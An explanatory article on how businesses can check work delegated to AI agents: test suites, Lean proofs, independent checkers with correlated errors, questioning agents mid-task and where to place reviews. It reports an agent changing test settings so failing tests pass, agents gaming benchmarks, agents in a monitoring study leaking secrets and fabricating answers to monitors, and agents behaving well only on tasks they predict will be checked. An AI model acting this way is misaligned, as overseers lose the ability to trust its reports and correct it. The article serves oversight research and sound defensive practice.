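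Some errors are hard to see even while the work is in progress. One common programming language numbers list items from zero and another from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs without an error and the graph still looks right.

Passi and Singh add that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. Asking for more approvals may make this worse. Tomašev and colleagues warn that reviewers who get too many requests start approving them out of habit, and suggest interrupting people mainly when stakes or uncertainty is high.

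The reviewer may become what both groups of researchers call a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they couldn't really control. If the shop's developer had clicked "approve" beside "all tests pass, licences clear", the record would name the developer as responsible. But the developer could have seen the five-cent change only by opening the subagent's transcript, and might not have had time to do so.

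Passi and Singh's study is small and doesn't measure how often reviewers fail, but its recommendations address the causes it describes. It recommends that developers make it easy to connect a result to the work behind it, and show the few signs that matter for the task instead of a scrolling log. It also recommends that businesses give reviewers time, training, the authority to stop the work, and a right to obtain the records after an incident. The shop could usefully put "3 tests failed at first; test settings changed" next to the approve button.

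## Checking delegated results without seeing how they were produced

The shop could have caught the five-cent refund mistake without opening the subagent's transcript. If it had run the original 400 tests, with their original settings, on the delivered code, three would have failed. This check works because the shop already knows what a correct refund is and the subagent can't edit the shop's copy of the tests. It would still miss anything else the subagent did along the way, such as leaving a customer file in a public folder.

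Most delegated work is harder to check than a refund.

| Work | What a check can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the rules of logic | Whether that statement means what the reader thinks it means |
| Test suite | The code behaves as expected in the tested cases | Untested cases, damage elsewhere, and whether the tests match what the customer wanted |
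| Literature summary | The cited sources exist and support the sentences that cite them | Sources the agent missed or left out, and whether the overall picture is fair |
| Strategic recommendation | The sums are right and the quoted facts are true | Whether the advice is good, and which options the agent never considered |

### Proofs and the statements they prove

A formal proof spells out every step in enough detail for a computer to check it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, shows how fast these proofs have grown. Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 working years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, and reading it at one line a second would take 150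 days without sleep. The proof checker Lean checks every step, so nobody has to read it.

Someone does have to read the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows all the numbers to be zero. Lean would reject any proof of that version, so a true statement that is weaker than the reader expects is more dangerous. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its recent mathematics papers, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

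The same gap appears in proofs about software. One theorem about lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct, establishes that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. On its own, that would also be true of a program that compressed nothing. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes trying to break lean-zip with 105 million automatically generated test runs. The tests exposed no memory faults in the code that the proofs covered, but they found two bugs outside it, one in a part of lean-zip that had no proofs and one in the underlying Lean software that every such program relies on.

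A proof also doesn't limit what the accompanying code can do to the computer that runs it. Xena describes putting Anthropic's 13 million lines in a sandbox before trying to compile them, because AI-written code could in theory delete files.

### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

Tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 coding-agent runs that had passed every test in one of five benchmarks. An AI auditor wrote new tests for requirements in the task description and kept only the tests that the benchmark's reference solution passed. Under these added tests, 34.4% of the runs had violated a requirement. Some agents had overlooked a case, while others had gamed the test. For example, one agent made a compressed file small enough to pass by damaging it.

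A test can also pass whether or not the agent did the work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that projects had accepted. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code. A developer can easily spot this by running the new tests on the old code first.

Side effects and poor quality are harder to test for. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four software maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who wrote them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected good human work. Some patches broke other code, some didn't fix the problem, and others were just badly written. The agents date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to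 feedback, so current agents would probably do better.

### Summaries and advice

Suppose the shop asks an agent to summarise the research on why customers abandon online payments, and the summary has several hundred citations. A developer checks 20 at random and finds that they all support the text. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if 14% of the citations were wrong, a random sample of 20 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

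Checking a sample of an agent's citations will not reveal a study that the agent never found. A second search can help estimate how many studies are missing. If two agents each find 40 relevant papers and 32 are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 40 × 40 / 32 = 50. Between them they have found 48, so about two are missing. But the estimate assumes that the searches are independent. Two agents that use the same search engine will tend to find the same papers and miss the same ones, so the estimate will be too low.

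A recommendation is even harder to check. If an agent advises the shop to drop its payments supplier and build its own system, the shop can check the sums and read the contract. But it will learn only years later how the decision turned out, and it will never see what would have happened otherwise. Good advice sometimes ends badly, so even the outcome is weak evidence of whether one recommendation was good. The shop will probably ask for a second opinion.

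### Independent repetition

A second opinion is useful if it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as the first. Starting another agent isn't enough to ensure this. If a second subagent ran the shop's tests after the first had raised the rounding limit, it would also report 400 passes. For the check to be useful, the second agent has to work from the original request and files without seeing the first agent's answer. Ideally, it would also use a different model and different tools.

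Suppose code contains 1,000 faults and two checkers each miss 10% of them. The first misses 100. If the second checker's errors are independent of the first's, it misses 10% of those 100, so 10 faults (1%) get past both. If both miss the same faults, all 100 (10%) get through.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers' miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

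P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With two rates of 10%, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between errors | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.26 | 33 |
| 0.36 | 42 |
| 1 | 100 |

The total can even fall below 10 if the second checker is especially good at the cases the first one misses.

The middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured when 15 open models judged whether simple claims were true. The correlations averaged 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. In the example, choosing a second checker from a different family would let through 9 fewer faults out of 1,000. In the study, the benefit was small and inconsistent. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their activations, both models accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time in same-family pairs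 and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. A more accurate second checker may therefore be a better choice than one from a different company.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Other recent studies also find that models fail together, including models from competing companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the panel worth about

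9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. "Right" here means that they matched the majority of 100 human readers, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these errors may have been reasonable readings.

Mathematics leaves less room for interpretation. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 competition-style problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong. No system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, could have scored above 94.8%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only about 2.3% for these shared failures, so a business that measures its checkers two at a time may underestimate how often all of them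 fail. The 5.2% is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few errors in the answer key could have inflated it.

Majority voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Better models won't necessarily solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

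Forecasts are closer to strategic advice, and the overlap is larger there. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula for Kohli's panel, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. If the shop asks three models whether to drop its supplier and gets a yes from all three, it learns little more than it would from one.

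A business can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. For example, the business could ask two checkers whether the subagent changed a test setting, then whether it left every test setting unchanged. If both checkers answer yes to both questions, they share an error. In the study, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so the method couldn't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the right answer.

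Independent checkers also offer less protection against an adversary than against accidents. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's notes for a July release, describes a repaired fault that could have let Lean accept a false theorem. A second proof checker didn't have the fault, but the notes warn that a malicious proof could exploit separate faults in both checkers.

### Questioning an agent while it works

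A monitor can also question an agent while it is still working. In *Interactive Monitoring*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such questions reduce misbehaviour. They gave agents ordinary jobs, such as emailing meeting agendas, and in some runs added a hidden task against the user's interests, such as leaking a secret key. After each completed action, a monitor could ask a question or wait. It couldn't block or undo anything, and it didn't know which runs had a hidden task. The agent could ignore the question, but the question stayed in its context.

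The main experiment used ten tasks and five agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning and DeepSeek's V4 Flash. The main monitor was Claude Opus 4.7.

| What the agent received | Runs in which it completed the hidden task |
| --- | --- |
| A warning that questions might come, but no questions | 46.0% |
| Frequent generic questions | 44.4% |
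| Questions about its actions when something seemed unclear or worrying | 29.3% |
| Frequent questions about its actions | 20.7% |

Frequent, specific questions lowered completion by 25.3 percentage points compared with the warning alone. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 8.7 to 42.7 points, but two repeats gave similar reductions of 28.0 and 26.3 points. Completion fell for all five agents. It fell in seven of the ten tasks and didn't change in the other three. Across three rounds of a separate set of coding tasks, the reduction was 15.8 points. Weaker monitors also helped, with GPT-4.1 mini lowering completion by 16.7 points among the three agents that scored above it on a general measure of ability.

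When the agents' instructions allowed them to deceive the monitor, completion still fell from 53.8% to 32.5%, even though 27% to 30% of the assessable answers contained a demonstrable fabrication. The agents' honesty therefore doesn't explain the result. Later reviewers judged runs more accurately when they could see the monitor's first question, which pointed them to a suspicious action. Seeing the agent's answer as well didn't consistently help.

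Continued questioning seems to matter more than any single question. When the researchers replayed runs up to the same first question, completion was 44.0% if the monitor then stopped asking and 21.3% if it continued. A single specific question did slightly better than a single generic one, but the difference could be due to chance.

Questioning agents can interfere with their ordinary work. Even in runs with no hidden task, the main monitor asked an average of 9.9 questions when it questioned intensively, and the agents' success at that work fell by an estimated 8.8 points. When questions were asked only if something seemed wrong, success fell by at most about 3 points with any of the three monitors.

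Even intensive questioning failed to stop about a fifth of the hidden tasks. Each question comes after the action that prompted it, so a monitor may ask about a leaked key only after the email containing it has been sent. In one financial task, a file share that served the hidden goal stayed active despite later questions, and the final review found little that was suspicious. The researchers gave the agents their hidden goals, so the study doesn't show how often agents misbehave unprompted, or how an agent trained to evade monitors would respond.

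### When the subagent's context is gone

In the payments example, the main agent could ask the test subagent, "Did you change any settings between the two runs?" If the subagent still has its context, it can name the file, the old limit and the new one. The shop can then compare the answer with the file. Even an evasive answer might help the shop work out where to look.

Once the subagent's context is gone, the main agent can only start a new copy of the same model and show it the report. The copy can explain why a subagent might raise a rounding limit, but it has no more evidence than the main agent about whether this subagent did. Reloading a saved transcript restores most of the evidence, but a reviewer could also read that transcript directly.

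Asking questions after the subagent has finished also can't change what it does, and changing what the subagent did was the main benefit of asking in the experiment by Shan and colleagues. The main agent should therefore ask before the subagent finishes, and choose questions whose answers the main agent can check. For example, it could ask "How many tests failed in the first run?" rather than "Did everything go well?"

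### A theory of where to place checks

A business can't question every agent about every action, so it has to choose. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, published in June, offers a mathematical theory of how to do this. In the model, an agent gets a share s of some kind of task right, and a reviewer catches a share c of its errors. If the reviewer checks everything, the share of correct results that the customer receives is

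s + (1 − s)c.

Suppose the agent is right 66.7% of the time and the reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, so 90% of the results the customer sees are correct. If the agent's accuracy then drops to 50%, the customer still sees 85% correct results. Azevedo calls this *masking* and advises businesses to measure an agent's work before correction as well as after. A business that looked only at the final figure might give a failing agent more freedom.

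The model then chooses α, the amount of each kind of work to delegate under oversight. The cost of oversight rises with α² and is weighted by 1/√(s(1 − s)), while the system must still deliver a required amount of correct work. At the cheapest solution, the cost of delegating slightly more of a task must be in proportion to the correct work it adds:

2α / √(s(1 − s)) = λs.

Solving for α gives the main formula,

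α = (λ/2) × s√(s(1 − s)),

up to a maximum set by how far the business trusts the agent with that task. The quality target determines λ. The part after λ/2 is 0.25 for an agent that is right half the time, peaks at 0.32 when it is right 75% of the time, and falls to 0.10 at 99%.

Under a literal reading of the formula, an agent that is right 99% of the time is given less work than one that is right 75% of the time. Azevedo's reason is that reviewers rarely find errors in very reliable work. That is a sensible way to decide where reviewers should spend their time, but a strange way to decide what to delegate. The formula also has no term for the harm a mistake would do, so a step that rarely fails but could empty customers' accounts would get little attention.

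Another result is easier to use. To reach a quality target q, the reviewer must check at least

(q − s) / ((1 − s)c)

of the results. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the reviewer catches 80% of errors and the shop wants 97% of results to be correct, someone has to review 87.5% of them. If the answer is above 100%, the shop needs a better agent or a better reviewer.

According to the theory, checks should go early in a chain and at any point whose output feeds several others, because one correction there protects everything that depends on it. If two branches depend on the same source, the business should check the source as well as the point where the branches meet. More generally, it should add checks where they would most improve the final result, which may not be where errors are most common. At the shop, this would mean checking the subagent's brief and the test settings before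 spending more time on the release decision, which depends on both.

Azevedo tested the theory on simulations built from its own assumptions and on a reconstructed software project, but didn't compare it with strong alternatives. The theory assumes that agents don't adapt to the reviewer, that the reviewer always catches the same share of errors, and that components fail independently. These assumptions are the ones most likely to fail if agents act strategically.

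Suppose a reviewer checks half of 1,000 tasks and catches 80% of the bad ones it sees. If 100 of the tasks are bad and they are spread evenly, it catches 40. If the agent can predict which half will be checked and behaves well on those tasks, the reviewer catches none, and the agent's measured success rate looks perfect. Several agents that coordinate could also fail together at the worst moment. Random, unannounced checks would help with agents that predict the reviewer's choices, but the theory's numbers would no longer be reliable.

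### The case for checking only results

Someone who needs a theorem to be true doesn't need to know how an AI found the proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it. Such a mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument, but the formal theorem is still proved.

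A business can check an agent's results even if the agent is dishonest or doesn't write down its reasoning. As models do more reasoning without writing it down, businesses will have less of it to read, but a refund will be as easy to check as it is now. Checking results is often faster too, since running 400 tests takes far less of a developer's time than reading a long transcript.

Checking only the result can miss side effects, but a business can limit these without understanding the agent. It can run the agent in a sandbox with no internet access, let out only the finished code, and test that code on a clean machine. If nothing else escapes the sandbox, deleting it removes any other changes the agent made. A business can also ask for results in a form it can check, such as a summary that quotes the exact passage behind each claim.

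### The case for reading the reasoning too

This approach needs someone to write down what a good result is, and people often can't. Software is among the easiest work to test, yet a third of the passing runs that Yao and colleagues examined had broken a requirement. There may be no way to test a strategic recommendation until the money has been spent. An agent that negotiates with suppliers or sends emails also can't work in a sandbox, because its job requires it to affect the outside world.

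Results are also little help in predicting what an agent will do next. The shop could correct the five-cent mistake and still not know whether to write a clearer brief or use a different model.

The argument for reading an agent's reasoning is stronger when the stakes are high, because several checks on the same result may share a blind spot. Reasoning is a different kind of evidence, so a monitor that reads it may miss different faults. In the earlier example, two checkers with a correlation of 0.26 let through 33 faults out of 1,000. If a monitor that read the reasoning missed 20% of faults, independently of the other two, about 7 would remain. Misleading reasoning would weaken this assumed independence, so the argument is for reading the reasoning as well as checking the result.

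An agent might advise a shop to drop its payments supplier without having considered renegotiating the contract, or after relying on a single sentence in a competitor's brochure. The shop might discover this by reading the agent's reasoning, but could miss it by checking only the sums in the final recommendation, which could all be correct.
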